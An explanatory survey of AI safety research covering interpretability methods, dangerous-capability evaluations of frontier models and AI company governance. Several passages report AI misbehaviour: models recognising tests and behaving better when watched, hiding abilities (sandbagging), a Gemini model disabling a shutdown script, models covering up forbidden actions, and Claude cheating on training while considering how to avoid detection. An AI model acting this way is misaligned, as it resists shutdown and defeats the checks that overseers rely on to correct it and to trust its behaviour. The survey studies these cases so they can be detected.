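Interpretability research has had many of the things that help a research programme settle, including a clear goal, plenty of staff and, for a time, a favourite method. Many of its researchers hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, and in 2024 much of the field was working on one tool for this, the sparse autoencoder. The tool then did badly in several tests. By December 2026 the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both turned mainly to nearer-term safety work, and the field still had no accepted measure of success.

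### The original aim

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer a network, much as a programmer might recover the logic of a program from its machine code. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: splitting the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing whether the descriptions are right.

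A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to understand a network one neuron at a time. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across several of them. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy case in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) wrote that his team at Anthropic was concentrating on superposition to lay a foundation for everything else. Some researchers hoped that a complete list of the concepts a model represents, which they call features, would let them check, for instance, that it would never lie.

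### How a sparse autoencoder works

At any point in a network, its activity is a list of numbers, *h*, with one number for each neuron. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Its first half, the encoder, works out how strongly each feature is present and sets most of these strengths, *z*, to zero. Its second half, the decoder, multiplies each strength by that feature's fixed pattern of neuron activity and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, *ĥ*. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

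loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + α × (sparsity penalty on *z*)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second term grows as the autoencoder uses more features or uses them more strongly, and α sets its weight relative to the first.

Suppose a network has two neurons with activity (3.1, 3.9), and the dictionary holds three features, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The loss is the squared error plus α times the sum of the feature strengths, with α = 0.1. Using A at strength 3.1 and B at 3.9 reproduces the activity exactly, so the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 7.0 = 0.70. Using only C at strength 5 gives (3, 4), which is off by 0.1 on each neuron, so the loss is 0.02 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.52. Training therefore favours using C alone, even though the result is slightly inaccurate.

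Researchers then read the texts in which a feature is active and try to identify what it represents. Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the strongest features.

The loss used to train a sparse autoencoder does not directly reward features that people can understand or that the network uses. Researchers hoped that sparsity would produce both. In 2024 Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, and Google DeepMind said its interpretability team's two main goals were to scale up the method and study its basic science. Teams could compare their results by reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity, so for a while the field had something close to a common score.

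Sharkey and colleagues, who include researchers from both companies, listed the weaknesses of this programme in early 2025. When researchers replaced GPT-4's internal activity with an autoencoder's reconstruction of it, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. Researchers had no agreed definition of a feature, and often did little to test their descriptions of what a part of a model does. The lack of a definition is the most basic problem, because without one nobody can tell whether a dictionary of features is correct.

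### A test against a simpler method

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the DeepMind team tested sparse autoencoders on a task that was useful in its own right, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Their detectors read the activity of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open-weight models. They compared linear probes with probes that used only one or a few of an autoencoder's features. A linear probe gives every neuron a weight, learned from labelled examples, and adds up the weighted activity. The team expected the autoencoder probes to cope better with unfamiliar prompts, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

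They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and held back 1,014 similar ones for checking. Another 3,850 prompts came from different datasets and used tricks the probes had not seen, including new jailbreaks. Some of these looked harmful but were innocent, such as a request to find synonyms for the key words in a dangerous question.

The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. This score is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Probes that used a single feature could not fit even the training examples. Probes with about 20 features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders also seemed to lose relevant information, since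 a linear probe trained on their reconstructions scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activity.

The linear probe scored 0.999, so the autoencoders could effectively do no better than tie with it. Inspecting the autoencoders' features had also helped the linear probe. The team noticed that a feature responding to question marks was among the best at separating the two sets of prompts, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other such differences before the final test; otherwise the linear probe might have learned them too. Smith and colleagues also came to doubt their original reasoning, and were no longer sure that even a perfect autoencoder should do better than the probe on this task.

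The DeepMind team based its change of course on more than this one result. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested similar probes on many datasets and found no consistent advantage over simpler methods. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say they were "initially tricked by promising results" that vanished once they tried hard to find a good rival method. Two of the five researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on the DeepMind test, so the studies are only partly independent. But other groups had also reported disappointing results when using autoencoders to steer models or make them forget dangerous knowledge. The DeepMind team made autoencoder research a lower priority, kept autoencoders as a tool for exploration, and guessed that the field had invested too much in them.

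### Different runs, different features

If autoencoders recover the concepts a network uses, two autoencoders trained on the same network should find the same concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other and counted the two as shared if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles.

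The two runs shared 42 per cent of their features on a small model, Pythia 160M, but only 30 per cent on the larger Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features. Even across nine runs on the small model, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical run appeared in no other. Many of these had clear meanings, so they weren't just noise. An older type of autoencoder was more consistent, but agreement between runs fell as dictionaries grew, which is a bad sign for a method meant to scale up.

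Gerasimov and colleagues took up the question a year later with 96 autoencoders trained on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. On average, a feature from one run reappeared in about 75 per cent of the others. This figure is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's because the model, dictionary size and matching rule were different. Most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing the unstable features did little damage to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as they did stable ones.

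Although the unstable features did not recur individually, together they covered much the same region of the network's activity in every run. The features from different runs seem to be like grids laid at different angles over the same field, which share no lines but can both be used to draw accurate maps.

This is a good example of results building on one another, and it makes the disagreement between runs less alarming. It does not support the hope of a single correct list of features, because no way of dividing up the shared region is more correct than another. A small average effect also gives only limited reassurance about safety, since a concept that mattered only in a rare disaster would have a small average effect too. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9 per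 cent of those features. They may do better or worse on real networks, but nobody can check because the true features are unknown.

### The turn to pragmatic work

On 1 December 2025 the DeepMind team explained its new direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team argued that near-complete reverse-engineering was still far out of reach, while partial understanding was already useful. It advised researchers to start from a goal that matters for safety, choose a "proxy task" (an objective test on today's models that would show progress towards that goal), and try simple methods first. The team thought its own work on autoencoders in 2024 had gone slowly because it had measured reconstruction error and sparsity, and nobody knew how small an error would be small enough.

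Their main example was Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests dropped to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the model's activity that corresponded to this recognition, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The team did not need to reverse-engineer the model to do this, and features from sparse autoencoders worked no better than the simpler direction.

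In another case the DeepMind team hardly used interpretability. A Gemini model solving maths problems sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about which of two instructions took priority. When they told it that shutdown did, it always complied. Nanda and colleagues accept that their proposal is broader than mechanistic interpretability, and say they don't mind what people call it.

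One reader welcomed the post by quoting Kuhn's remark that paradigms win their status by solving a few problems that practitioners recognise as acute. The comparison is apt, except that Kuhn's practitioners agreed on which problems were acute, whereas under the pragmatic approach each team picks its own. Another reader doubted that Newton or Darwin could have explained in advance how their theories would be useful, and feared that favouring work expected to be useful within ten years would steer people away from such discoveries. Nanda and colleagues concede that this might be true, but still think curiosity-driven work is over-represented because researchers enjoy it most. They suggest checking after about two weeks whether a line of work shows promise.

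The approach spread quickly. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimated that 30 to 60 people were working on it full time. A year later Anthropic's team, long the leading advocate of full understanding, announced a similar change. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) said the team now favoured work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with basic research on how models think and generalise.

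Lindsey's reasons have more to do with new models than with the failings of autoencoders. Developers monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, and Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more than its predecessors without writing any. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs to find out why. The two companies therefore reached similar priorities for somewhat different reasons, which is better evidence of agreement than if one had followed the other. But their staff know one another well, and Lindsey commented on a draft of the DeepMind post.

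### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, gave a personal reply in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He compares pragmatic methods to finding a software bug by printing messages, which gives a few confusing clues at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which shows the program's state directly. He also argues that future systems will probably look very different from today's, and that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to know when it will stop working.

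Gao points to progress on circuits, the small sets of connected parts that produce a particular behaviour. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of over two dozen attention heads, each made up of 64 channels. His team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team did this by training new models designed to be easy to read, so the comparison with an ordinary model isn't quite fair. An early target is a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, a model from 2018.

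Gao thinks this work can be measured, too. One test replaces a feature's real activity with what its written explanation predicts, and checks whether the model still performs as well. Another checks whether a proposed circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. But Gao admits that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker ones. He regards this as a healthy sign that there is room to improve, but it also means the strict tests can't yet show which approach works best.

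A sceptical reader replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that merely aiming to answer particular questions more reliably is hard to distinguish from the pragmatic aim. A more sympathetic reader thought full understanding was worth pursuing because pragmatic tools may be quite limited in what they can achieve. For example, if developers use a probe to decide which models to keep, they gradually select for models whose bad behaviour the probe misses.

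In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire challenged the original case for autoencoders, arguing that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition. According to Zvi's *I Can See Everything*, he estimated that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (each neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) in the open-weight model Qwen3-32B have one main function. If so, single neurons may be usable as basic parts after all. Some OpenAI staff called it a historic moment, while interpretability researchers, including Gao, were reportedly much less enthusiastic. Zvi judges the work important but overstated. The estimate comes from preliminary audits, and Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer. OpenAI had discussed buying the company or working with it, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s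 Eye*. Whatever the outcome, the renewed dispute over what the basic parts are suggests that the research programme is not settled.

### Interpretability in audits of new models

Meanwhile, Anthropic has begun using interpretability to check models before release. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods used on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, lists autoencoder features that researchers labelled "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". During training, an automated system regularly sampled the model's transcripts and used such features to look for cheating, deception and signs that the model recognised a test. Anthropic used similar techniques on Claude Opus 4.7. Autoencoders therefore still have a practical use, though they are no longer the main route to full understanding. This fits the DeepMind team's view that they are good for discovering things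 nobody thought to look for.

In a newer method, described in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, researchers train Claude to describe its own activations in English. They judge a description by how well the original activations can be rebuilt from it, so the text replaces the list of features. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the descriptions referred to ways of avoiding detection. The method also helped the researchers find the training data that made an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answer English questions in other languages.

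Dubach reports in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that the descriptions indicated the model thought it was being tested on 26 per cent of the problems in a coding benchmark, but in under 1 per cent of real conversations. The difference suggests that the method is not simply inventing the idea. It is weaker evidence that the tested model had the thought, because the copy of Claude that writes the descriptions might recognise a benchmark problem and add the conclusion itself. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises the related objection that the describing model can hallucinate, and that nobody can trace which part of the activity led to which words. Tracking down the training data is more convincing because researchers can check the finding by changing the data.

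### Is there an accepted measure of success?

Researchers now widely accept that a complicated method should beat a simple one at something useful. The DeepMind team applied this rule to its own favourite method and acted on the result, which is consistent with a shared standard. But the rule leaves open which tasks count. Even the two pragmatic teams apply it differently, since Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking final results but not much help along the way.

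The rule also does little to show whether an explanation is true. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) catalogues cases where papers imply more than their evidence supports. For example, researchers may claim to have found *the* circuit behind a behaviour when several others would fit equally well. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods by whether their claims can be proved wrong, whether others can reproduce them, and whether they predict anything new. None meets all three standards. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility and get a "maybe" on the other two, while probes do better because their results are reproducible.

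*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) says that the field's scope and standards are still evolving. It describes six research orientations, including the pragmatic and the ambitious, and proposes a common framework for evaluating claims, which suggests that researchers do not yet share one. Its list of open problems includes the question of when safety requires mechanistic understanding at all. This helps to explain why the specialists in O'Brien's survey were so divided over feature and circuit analysis, since they could agree on the results so far and still disagree about whether such work was necessary.

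The auditing game is perhaps the most promising candidate for a shared test. One team trains a model to have a hidden goal, and another team, which doesn't know the goal, tries to find it. Researchers from either school could use any method, and their answers could be checked against the known goal. To compare results, different groups would have to test their methods on the same models, but Sharkey and colleagues found no agreed set of models for this. A method that reliably finds planted goals could still miss goals that arise in ordinary training if networks store the two kinds differently.

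## Testing models for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help someone make a weapon. The specialists in O'Brien's survey rated work on evaluations highest, and most leading developers publish some results when they release a model. Researchers have plenty of these tests, but experts still disagree about what a high score means for risk. Teams testing the same model have also obtained different results, even on simple tasks.

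### One evaluation, step by step

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, developed the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all used versions of it.

Evaluators first specify a threat. In biology, this is usually a novice who wants to make a dangerous virus and uses a model in place of an expert teacher. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) give developers a sample description to adapt, in which a small group has modest funds and at most an undergraduate science degree. They think there is more consensus about which capabilities would be alarming in biology and chemistry than in many other areas. Even so, some evaluators worry more about trained biologists, who need less help.

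The second step is to choose tasks that represent the threat. The test's questions are about fixing virology experiments that have gone wrong, and some include images. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, note that the answers are meant to be unavailable online and expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. They consider the test more informative than two other common benchmarks. One uses published laboratory protocols with artificial errors added, but a real attacker could look up the correct version. The other often resembles a science quiz.

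Evaluators then have to draw out the model's best performance, which they call elicitation. They can write better instructions, provide tools or allow several attempts, and these changes can raise scores substantially. According to a forum post, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 when it counted several attempts. A low score can therefore result from poor elicitation as well as from a weak model.

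Results also depend on how answers are scored. OpenAI asked its model o3 to pick one correct answer to each virology question, and o3 scored 59 per cent, the same as the earlier model o1. In SecureBio's recommended version, which requires models to select every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, point out that the first result suggests no progress between the two models and the second suggests a meaningful improvement. The question sets also differed slightly, so the answer format may not explain the whole difference. Written answers would avoid multiple choice, but they have to be marked. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, tested a language model as a marker and concluded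 that its accuracy needed more rigorous study.

Experts disagree most about the last step, which is to infer real-world risk. According to METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Sceptics reply that making a virus also takes a well-equipped laboratory and manual skills that people learn only by practice. Ho and Berg accept that written tests hardly measure either. But they doubt that manual skill is the main obstacle, and they note that many people already have access to laboratories. They consider a low score good evidence that a model poses little extra risk, but a high score ambiguous.

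### Questions that no longer separate models

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a standard way of scoring. It is the easiest kind of evaluation to repeat and the best for comparing many models. It stops being useful once models answer nearly everything correctly.

RAND, an American research organisation, examined how far this has gone in biology. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, asked what benchmark data can reveal about what AI can do now that it could not do before. They used item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for human exams. As Ai2, an AI research institute, explains, the method starts from the idea that some questions are harder than others and some are better at distinguishing strong performers from weak ones. A common version gives the probability of a correct answer as:

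P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates people or models with abilities near that difficulty. Suppose *a* is 1.5 and two models have abilities of 4 and 5. On a question of difficulty 2, they have a 95 and a 99 per cent chance of answering correctly, so their answers give little evidence about which is better. On a question of difficulty 4.5, their chances are 32 and 68 per cent. Researchers estimate all three quantities together from which answers are right and wrong.

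Ellison and colleagues found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information. A group of difficult tasks still separates the models, and recent gains are concentrated in those tasks. An overall score can hide such gains. If every model gets 80 of 100 questions right, a model that improves from 20 to 60 per cent on the other 20 raises its total by only eight points, from 84 to 92.

Researchers also expect the difficult tasks to matter for real-world risk, which makes the finding more worrying, but that expectation comes from theory. Item response theory can show which questions distinguish models, but not whether a model that answers them would help someone build a weapon. It may at least make testing cheaper. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, researchers analysed more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks and could predict a model's performance from 1 to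 3 per cent of them.

### What happens when people use the models

An uplift study tests the inference to real-world risk more directly, by comparing people who have a model's help with people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a laboratory, run in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks the participants worked alone, in a fully equipped laboratory but without protocols, on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

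Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Nine successes are too few to show whether the models helped, and the result is compatible with anything from a large reduction in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. The group with models was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and a later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated an improvement of about 1.4-fold on a typical task, with a range that included no benefit. Models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

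The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 27 per cent of the group with models would complete the core tasks. The virologists' median forecast of 40 per cent was the least accurate, and the superforecasters' 16 per cent was the closest. Knowing the subject evidently did not help people predict laboratory results from benchmark scores.

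The same people estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cost $1 trillion. The middle half of their first answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent. After they learned the trial's results, the median fell slightly, from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, and the range narrowed considerably. They had also seen one another's forecasts by then, which may explain some of the narrowing. Still, this is a rare case of an AI safety experiment changing experts' minds about a disputed risk.

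Other studies reach differing conclusions, partly because they measure different things. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) tested novices on computer-based biology tasks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026), a study led by Amazon, had novices write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The AI company Reflection also used written plans in a small trial, described in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

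| Study | Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Eight weeks of laboratory work | Internet only | No significant difference |
| Zhang and colleagues | Biology tasks on a computer | Internet only | 4.16 times as accurate with models |
| Gupta and colleagues | Written attack plans | Public tools such as internet search | Material uplift confirmed only for radiological weapons |
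| Reflection | Written plan for reconstructing a virus | Another model, Kimi K3 | Not statistically significant |

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital work than for physical work in a laboratory, which fits the first two results. But Reflection's trial, unlike the others, was meant to measure how much the company's model, Beam, would add to the existing danger, so it compared Beam with a model that already existed. If the two models had proved equally helpful, both could still have been dangerous.

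Before their study began, Gupta and colleagues defined who counted as a novice, which stages of an attack to cover and what size of effect would matter. They also distinguished between helping someone write a new plan and helping them improve an existing one. Experts marked the plans without knowing who had used a model. Other evaluators could copy this design, although it assesses only written plans, and a convincing plan is much easier to produce than a weapon.

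Uplift studies are also slow. METR, which helped with the laboratory trial, says that companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and preparing its release. Four new frontier models appeared while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of some leading biology benchmarks, so METR sees skilled staff as the scarcer resource. It recommends running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker benchmarks can be trusted.

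Such trials may also underestimate the danger, because 40 per cent of the participants with models never uploaded an image to get help with an experiment. The trials have also mostly studied novices. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's testing, Anthropic reported that PhD-level biologists wrote significantly better plans with models than with the internet alone, though even the best plans were not fully viable. Measuring what experts could achieve with models in a laboratory would be harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define.

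### What outside evaluators can add

In a third-party audit, an outside organisation tests a model or examines the developer's own tests. The main argument for audits is about incentives. Ho and Berg argue that a developer may test too little or understate what it finds, because a worrying result could oblige it to add safeguards. An outsider can rerun the tests and judge whether the developer tried seriously to elicit the model's capabilities.

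However, the company usually controls the access that auditors need. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. METR has also tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without the developer's involvement. SecureBio forbids companies to train on its questions and gives them only summary scores, so that they can't improve a model's results on particular tasks. It publishes its own account alongside the company's to prevent selective quotation.

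These arrangements make the results more trustworthy, but auditors are no better able than developers to infer risk from a score. After testing two pre-release versions of a model, SecureBio concluded that their potential to help experts with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration". This conclusion gives no probability of an attack, and another auditor could interpret the same scores differently. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits.

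### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It matters most when a test finds nothing wrong, because a model that recognises a test might hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than it would in ordinary use.

A test that finds no dangerous ability is less reassuring if a model can recognise the test and hide the ability. Suppose evaluators think there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and their test detects the ability in 95 per cent of models that have it and never in models that lack it. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability falls to about 5 per cent. But if a model with the ability would hide it half the time, the test would detect only 47.5 per cent of such models, and finding nothing would leave a chance of about 34 per cent. A positive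 result would be as strong evidence as before, since a model can't demonstrate an ability it lacks.

Nobody knows how often concealment happens. Recognising a test can change how a model behaves, though it doesn't always. In Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, misaligned behaviour rose when researchers suppressed the model's recognition of tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for evaluations that still work when a model recognises them.

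One response is to make tests more realistic. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents routine office tasks using realistic email, databases and files, and disguised signs that the environment was artificial. They still saw some behaviour that suggested an agent had detected the simulation. Better disguises may help for a while, but evaluators would have to keep improving them as models get better at detecting simulations.

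### A standard for reporting results

Readers can judge an evaluation only if they know how the developer carried it out. McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM, the Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports, for this purpose. The first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

- the threat a test stands for, and which scores would suggest that a dangerous capability is present or absent
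- how the developer built and marked the test
- which version of the model it tested, with which safeguards, and how it tried to elicit the best performance
- the scores and their uncertainty
- how people performed on the same test, or another basis for comparison
- what the developer concluded, and what evidence would have changed its mind

Three lead authors each expanded an earlier checklist by Luca Righetti, another member of the team, and then merged their drafts. They revised the merged checklist after comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Five people tested it on two company reports to check that they interpreted the criteria consistently. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. A developer may withhold hazardous details if an independent body confirms that it has seen them.

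STREAM measures only how well a developer describes its tests, so a thorough report on a poor test could score highly. This limited aim probably made agreement easier, because people who disagree about what a virology score implies can still agree that a report should state how many questions the model answered.

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to assess reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Taken together, the reports at least partly satisfied 16 of 23 criteria, eight of them fully. The best individual evaluation in Anthropic's report at least partly satisfied only 11 of 23, and the best in Google DeepMind's only five of 19. None of the reports gave a sample question, full details of elicitation or a concrete statement of what results would have changed the company's conclusion. The last omission is the most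 serious, because without such a statement a company can explain away almost any score.

All three reports came out before STREAM, so the comparison gives a baseline for measuring progress but doesn't show whether companies comply with STREAM. It also covers only companies that were already relatively open. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) later applied a tool to 101,843 benchmark results from 5,816 models and found systematic gaps in what developers and others report about evaluations in general.

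Companies may also resist some of the requirements. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, recommends publishing research questions, public benchmark results and a study's limitations, but sharing fully specified threat models and in-depth methods only within trusted networks. Some of that caution is reasonable, since a detailed threat model could help an attacker, but it means outsiders would have to trust the people inside the network.

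### Would two teams reach the same conclusion?

Government institutes have tried to measure how much results depend on the tester. In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Their scores on primary-school maths problems differed by more than five percentage points. The teams compared code and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and extracted its final answers differently. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent, close to the American 96.4 and the British 94.8.

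When three national teams gave a model the same reading comprehension test, it scored 82.7 for the American team, 77.5 for Singapore's and 73.3 for Britain's. The difference came from elicitation, meaning how each team prompted the model, and not from a mistake. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving the instructions it gave. These benchmarks were easy and had clear right answers, but a test of how much a model could help with a biological attack leaves testers far more room for such choices.

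Later exercises tested AI agents, which are harder to test because they take many steps and can fail in many ways. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) worked with institutes and government offices from nine members of the network to test agents on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks. They considered agent testing so new that they focused on methods rather than the models' performance. Baek's study was closer to a real replication, because the Korean and Singaporean institutes agreed on scenarios and criteria but then built separate systems for running the tests. None of the three agents completed every task both correctly and safely. That broad conclusion did not depend on a single testing system, but it is weaker evidence than two independent studies would provide because the institutes planned the study together.

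None of these exercises asked separate teams to decide whether a model posed a severe risk. Their results suggest that two competent teams would probably obtain similar scores if they first agreed on the questions, elicitation and marking. They would probably also clear a model that did badly on easy tests despite a serious effort at elicitation. But if a model outscores virologists on written tests, as several developers' models already do, the teams could agree on every score and still disagree about the danger.

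Testing for dangerous capabilities is much more widely adopted than most AI safety research, and is part of both company policies and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its researchers work on the same broad problem and have begun to build on one another's results, but they have not agreed on how to measure success. The group doing this work is also small. Righetti helped to write STREAM as well as the assessment of company reports and the paper on the laboratory trial, and the consultancy Nemesys Insights worked on both Amazon's and Reflection's studies. This overlap helps good methods spread, but it makes agreement between the studies weaker evidence than it would be if unconnected groups had done them.

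## AI governance beyond compute: company practice and policy aims

Governance researchers want AI companies to test for dangerous capabilities, undergo outside audits, make emergency plans, improve security and set rules about who may use a model. Experts broadly agree on these practices, and companies and lawmakers have adopted much of the list since 2023. But experts have not agreed on how much risk a company may take, and it is much less clear whether they share any larger aim for AI policy.

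### Fifty practices for AI companies

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of experts on what companies that aim to build AGI should do. The survey ran from 26 April to 8 May 2023, and 51 of the 92 people invited replied. About half of the respondents worked at such companies, and most of the rest came from academia or civil society. They rated 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

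On average, 85.2 per cent of respondents agreed with each practice and 4.6 per cent disagreed. Support reached 98 per cent for assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities, third-party audits, restrictions on how people may use a model, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The statement that drew the most disagreement, at 16.2 per cent, was that companies should avoid releasing a model much more capable than any existing one.

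Part of this agreement comes from the wording. The statements were abstract, and Schuett and colleagues suspect that more specific ones would have had less support. For example, two people may both want third-party audits while one imagines a week with the public version of a model and the other imagines months with a company's internal records. Respondents also spent a median of only 11 minutes on the survey. Like the contributors to the Singapore Consensus, they didn't have to choose between items.

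When respondents could name practices missing from the list, they suggested 50 more, only two of which came from more than one person. Some variety is unsurprising because the list already covered the obvious ideas, but it still suggests that the consensus depended partly on someone else drawing up the list.

Company staff rated the practices higher on average than academics did (1.54 against 1.16), but they seemed less keen than other respondents on practices that could delay a release. They gave an average rating of 0.5 to notifying a government before deploying a powerful model, compared with 1.5 from academics and 1.0 from civil society. They gave 1.4 to pausing development after finding dangerous capabilities, compared with 1.9 from other respondents. Neither difference was statistically significant with groups this small.

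About a quarter of respondents answered "I don't know" to the statement on enterprise risk management, a company-wide system for tracking and reducing risks of every kind. Schuett and colleagues think many of them did not know what the term meant. If so, many leading experts on governing AI companies were unfamiliar with a standard tool of corporate governance.

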